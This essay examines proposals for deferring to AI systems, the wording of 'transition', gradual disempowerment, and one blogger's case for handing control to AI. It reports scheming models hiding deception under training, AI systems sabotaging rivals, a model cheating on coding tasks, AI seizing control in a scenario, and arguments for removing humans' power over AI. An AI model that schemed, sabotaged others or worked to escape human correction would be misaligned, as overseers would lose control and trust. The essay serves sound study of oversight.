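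Under full deference, people rely on the systems for everything and no longer have control, in the sense that they would be in trouble if the systems turned out to be hostile. Reliance and loss of control are both matters of degree. Under partial deference, a company might let AI systems do alignment research that its staff cannot check, while people still decide when to train a new model and security measures still limit what the systems can do. Greenblatt and Stastny expect such task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference. They think the company should defer fully once the systems are good enough at all the work, because waiting for people would soon leave it far behind.

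The systems must also stay corrigible to some group of humans, or to an institution that humans run. They must accept this group's correction, tell it the truth, avoid manipulating it, and try to stop others from manipulating it, including any AI systems they build. Humans could then still settle long-term questions, such as how to govern the world. But corrigibility doesn't give people control, because it depends on what the systems are willing to do. Under full deference, people can't force the systems to stop if they choose not to obey.

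No company is likely to get the first systems exactly right, so the proposal relies on the systems to improve themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny say AI systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. For example, a system in the basin might realise that its idea of manipulation is too vague to apply to a superhumanly persuasive successor. It would ask its human overseers about the unclear cases and train the successor on a better definition. A system outside the basin might overlook the problem or resolve it badly, and its successor would start from that mistake. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they don't know how easy it is to reach.

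Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for systems that match the best human safety researchers in judgement and effort, and that continue to do so through the equivalent of decades of work. They think this would be enough even though the best researchers disagree strongly about AI, because a large AI workforce could pursue many approaches at once and settle a good number of the disagreements by experiment. In their view, poor judgement within the range of reasonable experts would slow the work but not usually ruin it.

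Greenblatt and Stastny define the "deference-goodness tax" as the research needed to keep systems of a certain capability in the basin, as a fraction of the research needed to reach that capability. Suppose a company and its rival have the same computing power, and the rival, which does no safety research, would need six months to reach a decisive level of capability. With a tax of 50%, the company would need nine months, so it would have to start three months ahead. With a tax of 1,000%, which they consider possible, it would need a lead of five years.

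The systems might reduce the lead they need by slowing competitors, for instance by arguing for regulation or sabotaging a foreign rival. They could also give away their safety methods to make competitors less dangerous. Greenblatt and Stastny also hope the tax will fall over time, because they expect abundant AI labour to help safety work more than capabilities work.

Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the systems' chance of managing the risks at ">90%?", with a lead of perhaps one month. This estimate assumes that deference starts well, with systems that are not scheming and are already good enough to improve their successors, so the chance that the whole plan works is much lower. For example, if a company had an even chance of starting well, and a bad start always led to failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would mean a 45% chance overall. Greenblatt and Stastny also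 call deferring in a rush hugely risky.

### The case for deferring early

The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* uses "Min-H", short for minimum handoff, for the lowest capability at which a company could defer to an AI system. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a system reaches Min-H when its general abilities would be sufficient for deference if it were also aligned and had any narrow skills it still lacked. It must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. Min-H measures only capability, so a system that reaches it may still be hostile.

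The roadmap's default is to stop raising general capability at Min-H, spend most of the lead time there on making the systems trustworthy, and then hand off. Pausing sooner would leave a company with weaker AI systems to help with its safety research, while continuing past Min-H would give it systems that are harder to control and more likely to scheme. But a company with a long lead could pause earlier and still have time to spend at Min-H, and one with a reliable way of preventing scheming in stronger systems could go further.

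Min-H could come late if AI systems remain much worse at conceptual research than at programming. They may then speed up AI development enormously before they are fit to take over safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to train the weaker skills deliberately, through tasks such as forecasting and research in confusing fields. They expect companies to neglect these skills otherwise, because customers cannot easily tell when an AI system has good judgement.

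A reader who condensed Greenblatt's argument into a diagram also added numbers. In this example, a rival is three months away from a runaway acceleration in AI research, and dealing with this would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, the AI systems would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as the human researchers.

The reader's estimate multiplies three main factors. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people, having 100,000 workers instead of 1,000 might multiply progress by 10 to 20, and working around the clock might triple it. The product, 1,500 to 3,000, is several times what the argument needs. However, Greenblatt and Stastny also use 50 as the systems' effective speed, and that figure may already include working at night. Without the factor of three, the product is 500 to 1,000.

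The benefit of extra workers is more doubtful, because a hard conceptual problem may need one long chain of thought that nobody can divide among 100,000 researchers. If neither extra workers nor longer hours helped, the systems would complete 12.5 years of work in three months, half the lowest estimate.

Human checking would limit them even more. If people had to do just 1% of 25 years' work at their own speed, that part alone would take three months. The reader guessed that better methods of supervision could make research perhaps ten times as fast with reasonable safety, but not a hundred times. This is why the argument leads to full deference. But the conclusion depends on the figure of 25 to 125 years, which is also a guess. Work that would take people two years would need to go only eight times as fast, and by the reader's estimate people could still supervise it at that speed.

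The case for early deference also depends on the following assumptions:

- The leading company is willing to stop at Min-H and spend its lead on safety. A company that intends to race will not follow the plan.
- The judgement of good human experts is enough for the work. If it isn't, deferring early puts systems in charge that will make serious mistakes.
- Systems at the minimum capability are not already extremely powerful. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that the work might require learning from limited information as efficiently as the best human experts. A system that could do this, and could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman.
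- More capable systems are more likely to scheme. The opposite might be true if larger models needed fewer training examples, because people could then grade each example more carefully.
- Waiting would not help in other ways. In reality the rival might stumble, or governments might agree to a pause, and a company that had already deferred to scheming systems would lose the benefit of either.

The last assumption, that the three months are fixed, is the easiest to overlook because it is built into the calculation. Greenblatt and Stastny say a company should compare how much another month of human preparation would improve the systems with how much the systems could achieve if they had that month instead. If someone can extend the deadline, preparation takes up a smaller share of the time available, and the case for deferring early becomes weaker.

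### Yudkowsky's challenge

All these proposals require AI systems with better judgement than the people who train them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, asked Clymer how anyone could produce such a system. He also asked how humans who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI system to give them good ones.

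Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy training an AI system in 2020 using only its own writings. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest to find its own errors, the judges give the prize to someone who thinks AI is even less dangerous than the foundation does. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could use these judgements to train a system that would tell it that its forecasts were groundless. Others in the discussion objected to his description of the foundation's real forecasts, but the problem does not depend on them. People can train a system to produce solutions they can recognise, but otherwise they will reward whatever persuades them. Yudkowsky said that his own institute would face the same difficulty.

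Clymer replied with a deliberately simple scheme. Developers train a system to imitate Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Several copies of it then build and test an imitation that can do six months of work, and so on until the imitations can do decades of work. Each imitation has to judge a system only slightly more capable than itself.

A sceptic compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that the humans at the start of such a chain could not control the systems at the end, but he thought their trust in those systems would still be justified. He reasoned that if people have good reason to trust the first system, and that system is competent to establish that the second deserves trust, then they have good reason to trust the second, and eventually the last.

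Small errors could accumulate. Getting from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings, and if each had a 95% chance of preserving trustworthiness, all seven would succeed only about 70% of the time. Clymer answered that trustworthy imitations would watch for such errors. They might maintain a population of imitations that tend to fail in different ways, so that some would notice when others went wrong. Greenblatt and Stastny rely on the same kind of self-correction, and both arguments depend on a good first system.

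Yudkowsky doubted that developers could train a system to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level would start to reflect on itself. Another commenter objected to the step from three months to six, arguing that some problems have stages that must be done in order, so ten researchers with three months each cannot always replace one researcher with six. The commenter added that the research group Ought had already tried roughly this experiment, without success.

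Clymer said he had chosen the imitation scheme because it was easy to discuss. In practice, he expected developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers and then fine-tune them on ones harder to check. The commenter replied that this did not answer Yudkowsky's question, because good performance on checkable tasks might not carry over to judging whether the next generation of AI was safe.

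Clymer's best answer was that developers could watch how a system revises its conclusions. They may be unable to check the final ones, but they can see whether the system responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't faking, he would expect a long period of reasoning to end about as well for the system as it would for those people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, saw the possibility of faking as the central problem. He argued that developers who detect scheming and train against it may only teach the system to hide it better, and will have trouble telling whether this has happened. He compared Clymer's post to a plan for a nuclear reactor that leaves out how to keep the uranium from going critical. Clymer agreed that preventing this kind of deception was the main problem for humans to solve, but he expected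 experiments to help. For example, researchers could train against one detection method, then use another to check whether the scheming was gone or only hidden.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest a way to measure whether good judgement carries over to tasks that people cannot check. Developers would deliberately train systems under poor supervision, examine the results under much better supervision, and see how much worse the systems behaved than they had appeared to. They could vary the quality of supervision and the difficulty of the tasks, look for a trend, and extend it to tasks that nobody can supervise. They could also test the systems in a field that people understand better, such as string theory, or see whether the systems can reproduce unpublished safety research.

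These tests are the strongest reply to Yudkowsky because they could reveal a problem before anyone defers. If systems trained under poor supervision had learned mainly to please their supervisors, better supervisors would find out. But developers would still have to extrapolate beyond the hardest task they could check, and a scheming system might behave well in every test. Greenblatt and Stastny accept this second limit, so they want developers to rule out scheming by other means first.

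### Unwilling and incompetent researchers

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two ways that AI systems doing alignment research could fail. They might not try very hard because they care more about appearing to succeed, or they might try hard but make innocent mistakes because they aren't good enough at difficult alignment problems. He thinks the second could be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. A lack of effort is noticeable even on fairly easy tasks, so users complain and developers can work on the problem. If developers solved it, the systems would seem well aligned, but their answers to the hardest questions might still be wrong in ways that neither they nor humans could see.

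A perfect lie detector would not flag a system like this, and the system would unknowingly pass its mistakes on to its successors. The last system in Clymer's chain could therefore be wrong even if every system in the chain were honest.

Greenblatt and Stastny give both failures considerable weight. On the present course, they think somewhat more of the risk comes from deferring to systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from deferring to schemers. They think scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk if a careful developer had months to prepare. In a reply to a reader of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project agreed that making AI systems philosophically competent might be very difficult and might not happen by default. Its main plan gives many people years to work on this with roughly human-level AI systems, time that a company with a three-month lead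 would not have.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge safety research by giving them 92 pairs of research proposals and asking which of each pair experienced safety researchers preferred. To make the answers reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the study used only judgements that they described as strongly confident. An experienced researcher would agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

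With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may be little better than guessing. The score was also well below the estimate for human researchers. Claude agents had done better than human researchers in the experiment on known alignment failures, but in that experiment benchmarks scored every method they tried.

A reader of the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model might do better if it could spend a week reading and running small experiments before choosing. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not which proposals would have produced better research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed with them, which is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's problem.

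These results count against assuming that good judgement about safety research will develop along with other abilities, though they don't rule out deference to later systems. A company that used general capability to decide when its systems were ready could easily defer to them too soon.

### Taking advice and deferring fully

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to train a larger model, and the system recommends waiting three months. The executives read its reasons, ask their own researchers and decide to wait. They have taken advice that they could have refused. They could also ask the questions that Lange recommends. They knew how well the system had done on similar questions, could look for an expert who disagreed, and had information about the company that the system might have lacked.

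These questions would be much harder to ask under full deference. Nobody could have validated a system's decisions about superintelligence before superintelligence existed. The experts best able to contradict the system would be other AI systems, perhaps copies of the same one. People would follow the research at a fiftieth of its speed, so they would seldom know anything relevant that the system had missed. By Lange's first condition alone, people should not defer, because questions about superintelligence lie outside any field in which the system has proved itself. Greenblatt and Stastny would answer that withholding deference is also risky if a less careful rival is three months behind.

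Executives who follow advice can also change their minds without the adviser's help. Once they have fully deferred to AI systems, they can tell the systems to stop, and corrigible systems will do so, but the executives have no other way to stop them.

People might still be busy after deferring. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AI systems would consult humans they trusted on subjects the AI systems had not yet mastered, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting. A philosopher might spend months answering phone calls from AI systems, with the AI systems as the "users" and the humans as the "assistants". She would give advice, and the AI systems would decide whether to take it.

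## Transition: gradual change described without naming who decides

In plans for advanced AI, "transition" means the change from today's world to one with very powerful AI. Several organisations that work on this change use the word in their mission statements. A transition requires only something that changes, whereas a handoff has a giver and a receiver, and deference has someone who defers and someone whose judgement they accept.

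### The word in mission statements

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the mission statement, the world makes the transition and Anthropic ensures that it does so safely, but there is no mention of who builds the AI. The word "through" is also unusual here, because people go through a tunnel or a crisis and come out somewhere else, and the statement includes no destination.

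In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page about its values, Anthropic takes on the larger task of "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution".

Askell and colleagues supply much of what the mission statement omits. They say that Anthropic is developing a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. They call this a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. They think a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously and with less commercial pressure. They would be reasonably optimistic about a world with highly advanced technology and a balance of power roughly like today's, an outcome that people could later check.

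In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, chief executive Sam Altman called "successfully transitioning to a world with superintelligence" perhaps the most important project in human history. The phrase has no subject, so it does not specify who would carry out the transition. Altman preferred a gradual transition because it would give people and institutions time to adapt and regulate. He did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI (AI systems generally smarter than humans) forever.

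Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more developers are trying, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". OpenAI wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The argument has some force, but OpenAI was one of the growing number of developers that made stopping difficult.

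OpenAI's statements from 2023 to 2026 leave open the possibility of slowing AI development. In 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and in *Governance of superintelligence* the company suggested a possible limit on how fast the most capable AI could improve each year. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) warns that "the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways" and leaves open whether the whole field should slow development. Altman does not use the word "transition" in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that democratic processes, and not only AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

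*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published about six weeks later, also uses the word in setting out OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher. The meaning of "we" changes over three consecutive sentences. In the first, "we" are OpenAI, which may have AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. In the second, "we" need AI systems to work alongside us on alignment. In the third, the systems are supposed to help with "the transition to the post-AGI world", and the future is to be something that "we collectively decide". This last "we" is apparently everybody, although OpenAI alone has decided to build the researcher.

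The other two organisations don't build AI. Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies "how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems". On other pages it names who would navigate it, which is society in *Careers* and humanity in *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a page seeking donations. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has a podcast that aims to "help the world safely navigate the transition to transformative AI", according to a hiring notice on an episode page by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

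| Source | Who makes the transition? | What changes? | What is the end state? | Is not going ahead an option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission, in Askell and colleagues | The world, while Anthropic ensures safety | Transformative AI arrives | None in the mission itself | Anthropic could have abstained, but the world probably couldn't |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nobody in the sentence | AI goes from below human level to far above it | "A world with superintelligence" | Slowing down is, but stopping for ever isn't |
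| Altman and Pachocki | "Us" | AI does more of the research, and the economy reshapes around it | "The post-AGI world" | Slowing down "when needed" is |
| Forethought | Nobody, society or humanity, depending on the page | Superintelligent systems arrive | A world that contains them | The mission doesn't mention it |
| 80,000 Hours podcast, in Rodriguez and Cox | The world | Transformative AI arrives | Transformative AI | The notice doesn't mention it |

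When these statements name an end state, they describe a world in which some technology exists, without specifying who governs that world. "A world with superintelligent AI systems" fits both endings of *AI 2027*, including the one in which AI systems seize control. Only adverbs such as "safely" and "successfully" distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in these statements.

"Navigate" has a similar limitation, because a navigator chooses the route for a voyage that someone else has usually decided on. But organisations that use the word can still take stopping seriously. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, the treaty in *AI 2040*, above the interview containing the 80,000 Hours notice. The treaty lets a pause in AI development continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The plan's creators estimate a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

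### How a noun can leave out the actor

Linguists use the term nominalisation for making a noun out of a verb or an adjective. It lets a writer describe an action without saying who did it. An active sentence needs a subject, so "The board closed the factory" names who acted. The noun phrase "the closure of the factory" is grammatical without mentioning the board, though the writer can add it back ("the board's closure of the factory").

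A reader can usually notice a missing actor by turning the noun back into a verb. "Closure" becomes "close", and the reader asks who closed the factory. This doesn't work for "transition", because the verb's subject can be the thing that changes, like the ice in "the ice melted". "The world transitioned to superintelligence" is a complete sentence that doesn't identify who built the superintelligence. The subject can also be whoever causes the change, as in "the manager is transitioning her staff to new software". "Anthropic is transitioning the world to transformative AI" would therefore be grammatical, but it would immediately make readers wonder who had asked Anthropic to do this.

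"Handoff" is also a noun that people often use without naming anyone, but a reader knows that a handoff must have somebody on each side and can ask who they are.

Sentences with passive verbs can also leave out who is acting. Askell and colleagues describe a system of checks in which "AI agency is incrementally expanded" as trust grows. Elsewhere in the constitution, they say Anthropic will try to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Both passages describe the same policy, but readers learn only from the second that Anthropic would decide how much independence its systems get.

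Leaving out the actor isn't always evasive. Some changes, like the arrival of winter, have no one behind them, and a mission statement has room for only a few words. Psychologists have tested whether such wording changes how much people blame someone for an accident. Even if it doesn't, it makes some questions harder to ask. A journalist can ask a company when it plans to hand off its safety research, but if a plan says only that the world will transition, it's harder to know whom to ask.

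### Transitions in energy and government

People use "transition" for other large changes without much confusion. The "energy transition" is the replacement of fossil fuels with low-carbon sources. Governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" at the United Nations climate conference in Dubai in 2023, and the British parliament had already set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Voters who dislike the target can support a party that would delay or abandon it. But the phrase leaves out who pays, which is partly why trade unions began campaigning for a "just transition" that would protect workers in the old industries.

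A transition to democracy has an even clearer end state. After Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spain's unelected parliament passed a law to replace itself with an elected one. Voters approved the law in a referendum in December 1976, elected the new parliament in June 1977 and approved a constitution in December 1978. Spaniards call this period "the Transition". The name leaves out who acted, but anyone can look up who took each step and when. Politicians settled some of the terms in private, but the public could still reject the results.

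A named end state also lets people recognise failure. In February 1981, armed officers seized the Spanish parliament and held its members overnight. If the coup had succeeded, people would have seen it as a failure of the transition, because the intended end state was democracy.

The AI transition has no comparable test. Suppose that in 2045 AI systems do most of a country's work and draft nearly all its laws. Ministers approve the drafts because they can't improve on them, and most citizens are richer than their parents were. The organisations with "transition" in their missions might disagree about whether the transition had been safe. Some researchers would say the citizens had lost control of their country, while at least one philosophical blogger would consider this close to the right way to govern, provided the systems were good enough.

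### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the pessimistic description in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control as AI systems become better at one role after another in the economy, culture and the state, even without the sudden leap in capability or coordinated betrayal that most loss-of-control scenarios involve.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why these institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that institutions need people to function at all.

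Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. When people do most of the producing and buying, the economy has to meet their needs to some extent, whatever anyone intends. People seldom notice that they rely on this dependence because it has always existed.

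Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too. If it does, wages will shrink, and companies will have less reason to care what people want because people will have less to spend. Strikes will achieve little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits will have less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work.

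Governments could in principle stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to weaken resistance in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. The resulting laws and attitudes would help them replace more workers and gain still more money and influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms and workers to go along with the change:

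- Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that let AI systems decide faster.
- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training.
- Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few comparable rules apply to AI systems.
- People stop preparing for jobs that they expect AI to take. If medical students avoided radiology for this reason, hospitals would run short of radiologists and buy the AI systems sooner.

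In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would live comfortably on income from investments or government payments while their influence over the economy dwindled. Output would grow quickly, and the usual economic measures would look good. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

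This argument rests on incentives, and its main uncertainty is how much institutions' good behaviour depends on needing people's work. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do no paid work, partly because they vote in large numbers. That suggests voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state does need, and there has never been a state in which nobody worked.

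Countries that depend on oil revenue are a somewhat closer comparison. Several Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens but give them little say in government, which resembles relative disempowerment. Norway also has oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. The comparison gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism, and some hope that strong institutions could withstand it if people built them in time.

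Kulveit and colleagues also write of a "transition towards an AI-dominated economy", which they say market incentives would drive. Leaving out the human actor therefore doesn't show that a writer approves of the change. But unlike "post-AGI", "AI-dominated" makes clear that AI would have the power at the end.

### Handoff as something to aim for

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that a process much like this could be the best thing to happen to humanity. The blogger wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post. Bentham's Bulldog says that one good form of handoff would resemble gradual disempowerment in some ways, except that power would pass to morally scrupulous AI systems instead of short-sighted, profit-seeking ones. AI systems would make more and more of the important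 decisions, and eventually nearly all of them.

The gradual change in the imaginary country of 2045 has three names, which lead to different questions about the same ministers and laws. "Transition" means that the country now has powerful AI. "Gradual disempowerment" means that its citizens have lost something, though not necessarily because anyone took it from them. "Handoff" suggests that they gave it away.

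The essay is unusually direct about what people would give up. Bentham's Bulldog writes that in the best future humans would be "disempowered in some sense", meaning they would not make most high-stakes decisions.

The case for this transition starts from three ways AI systems could become better decision-makers than people. They could be more virtuous, because developers can train them towards compassion and honesty, whereas evolution did not select for morality. They could be more competent at problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them on conflict. They could also be faster, which would matter if technology were changing too quickly for people to keep up.

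Bentham's Bulldog says that AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people, and treats this as evidence of virtue. Friendly answers are weak evidence, because Claude Opus 4.7 can hold a thoughtful conversation about honesty but often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that friendliness might be a façade and would wait for better evidence before handing off. The argument about speed depends partly on how fast people choose to develop AI, since a treaty that slowed development would give them more time to decide.

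On competence, the essay compares a human veto over superintelligent AI with letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would make his play worse. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while much of politics is disagreement about what to aim for. So a system could be far better than people at achieving goals and still have no special authority to choose them.

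Bentham's Bulldog replies that moral questions may also have right answers, and that most of the future's value may depend on finding them. One dispute is about whether to create more people. Totalists judge a population by its total welfare, so they favour adding any life worth living. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the most efficient way to increase total welfare is to create vast numbers of barely happy beings, critical-level theorists could consider the totalists' ideal world a bad one.

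The essay compares three possible worlds. In the first, someone shapes the future according to the right values; in the second, according to a compromise among reasonable moral views; and in the third, nobody shapes it according to any particular moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, which makes the third worth less than 1% of the first. Handing off to the right AI systems would probably lead to the first world if there are objective moral truths, and to the second if there aren't. Bentham's Bulldog expects the third if people stay in charge.

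In the compromise world, the AI systems would act as a kind of parliament representing the views people would reach after careful reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against using AI systems only as advisers, because people would ignore the advice that mattered most. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely act on it. An AI adviser that recommended drastic measures to help wild animals would probably have no more success. This is plausible, but it means the handoff would matter most where people object most strongly, and a defender of democracy would say that people most need a vote on those decisions.

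Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the vote is valuable in itself and thinks its value may lie in producing good decisions. The essay also argues that concern about disenfranchisement could favor a handoff. Most future minds may be digital, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* estimates that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans. If people neglected these minds and AI systems didn't, a handoff would benefit billions of beings for every human who lost influence. This argument requires that digital minds can be conscious, that someone will create them in vast numbers, and that AI systems would treat them better than people would.

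The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so they might not mind giving up control of them. Someone who mainly wanted to keep control over life on Earth could accept this compromise and still reject most of what the essay proposes for human governments.

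Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions until the AI systems met six conditions:

- They are aligned. There should be strong evidence that they aren't scheming, such as consistently good behaviour when they have important opportunities to misbehave.
- They are good at philosophy and genuinely interested in moral truth. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
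- They remain willing to change their values and don't want to fix their present ones for ever.
- They have coherent preferences that change only for good reasons. The author thinks current systems fail this test.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive. A system slightly smarter than people might take some important decisions, but only an immensely superior one should take most of them.
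- They have a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Humans should then make high-stakes decisions together with AI systems for a time before the systems take over.

These conditions are stricter than requiring a handoff to be done "safely". They also rule out a company handing off in a hurry because its rival is three months behind, unless the alternative is worse. Bentham's Bulldog allows that exception for alignment. But the essay doesn't say who would certify that the systems had met the conditions. Philosophers who can't agree about population ethics might not agree on whether an AI system had solved it. If its answers were strange, they would face Yudkowsky's problem of recognising better judgement than their own.

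### Who could remove the new decision-makers?

To make handoff seem less alien, Bentham's Bulldog compares it with representative democracy, in which citizens already hand power to the people they elect. The comparison is fair in that most citizens make few decisions of state. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, courts can overrule them in the meantime, and those who lose office have to live under their successors' laws. A representative differs from a king, who also decides on his subjects' behalf, largely in that the people can remove her.

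Under the essay's preferred route, people would lose this power in practice. Governments would give AI systems economic and political rights, and the systems would become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as an extension of the liberal tradition, which has repeatedly given rights to groups that lacked them. Humans could still vote, but if AI systems had 99% of the votes, the government could stay in office even if every human voted against it.

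Earlier extensions of the vote also differed in that nobody could quickly add a million women or factory workers to the population, whereas a company with enough data centres could copy an AI system a million times. If each copy had a vote, whoever controlled the copying could control the election. Bentham's Bulldog takes the danger of power grabs seriously and would regulate the production of AI systems, perhaps through an international project. Another proposal is to require leading models from several companies to agree before a plan goes ahead. Somebody would have to write and enforce these rules before the systems received the vote, because afterwards the systems would decide whether to keep them.

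The essay also suggests that an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If AI systems could vote in the convention, they would outnumber the humans who had called it. Restricting the vote to humans would deny the systems equal political rights, which were the reason for calling this route liberal. A country could still choose that restriction and keep humans in ultimate charge, at least on paper, but it would be harder to determine whether they could enforce their decision than to word the law.

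Bentham's Bulldog's other comparison is with later generations, who gradually take over society without anyone deciding to let them. This is closer to the process in the essay. Old people can't vote to remove the young, and they rarely want to freeze society's values when they retire, even if they dislike how those values are changing.

But each generation also gives way to the next, so no generation can defend its mistakes forever. AI systems need not die, and copies of one system could hold office for centuries. This makes the essay's third condition, that the systems stay willing to change their values, much more important than it would be for human heirs. The young also need the same food, air and hospitals as their parents and will be old one day, so they have selfish reasons to govern in a way that old people can live with. AI systems would have much less need of these things, so they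 would have to treat people well out of goodness or obligation.

A handoff to AI also differs from one generation succeeding another in who gives up power. By the time a later generation makes the laws, most of the people living under them belong to that generation, and most of the people it replaced have died. In a handoff to AI, people alive at the time would live under the new decision-makers, and so would their children.

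The essay also mentions children, since few people object that they can't vote. But children will be able to vote when they grow up, while humans under AI government would have no such prospect. The difference in ability that justified excluding them would probably keep growing.

### Whether anybody decides

A reasonable defence of "transition" is that the word leaves out who decides because nobody does. Suppose ten thousand companies replace their purchasing departments with AI systems because they would otherwise lose business. None of them has decided that AI systems should run the country's supply chains. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on changes of this kind. The Industrial Revolution also happened without anyone deciding that it should.

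This defence works well for the spread of AI through the economy, but less well for the development of the most powerful models, which only a few companies can train. OpenAI's recent statements allow for slowing that development when necessary, so its leaders evidently believe that identifiable people could slow it.

For government, the best evidence against the defence comes from an essay by Bentham's Bulldog, who raises the problem that if a handoff is gradual and decentralised, nobody may be able to check the six conditions, and answers that discrete decisions will still be necessary. AI systems could do much of the economy's work, take part in cultural life and behave like conscious beings, but it would not be a handoff unless people also gave them control over the legal system.

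Bentham's Bulldog means this to be reassuring, and to some extent it is. A legislature would have to pass laws that let AI systems own property, sit as judges or vote. Each law would have a sponsor, a text and a date, and legislators could vote against it. A sentence about "the transition to AI government" would leave out these details, just as "the Transition" in Spain leaves out the referendums.

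Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that these votes might come too late to matter. By the time a legislature considered giving AI systems the vote, its members might depend on AI companies for most of the state's revenue and on AI systems for their briefings. They would be in much the same position as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, whose objections only caused delay. Earlier decisions would then deserve more attention, such as which taxes replace those on wages and whether officials must be able to do their work without AI. Someone makes those decisions too, although few people would recognise them as decisions about who governs.

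OpenAI has connected the word "transition" with political choice. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes a policy paper in which the company says that earlier technological transitions "required proactive political choices" to spread their benefits. The paper's examples are the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments reformed an economy that industry had already reshaped. It was too late to decide against industrialisation, but they could still choose how to share its gains. They could act so late because employers still needed workers and politicians still needed workers' votes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who wait as long to make their choices about AI may no longer have that leverage.

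## Whether control can be taken back after a handoff

To reverse a handoff, people need four things:

- the formal right to overrule or dismiss the AI systems, under a law, a contract or the systems' own instructions
- the practical power to stop the systems, even if the systems resist
- the skill to do the work again, or something else they trust to do it
- the knowledge that something is wrong, early enough to act on it

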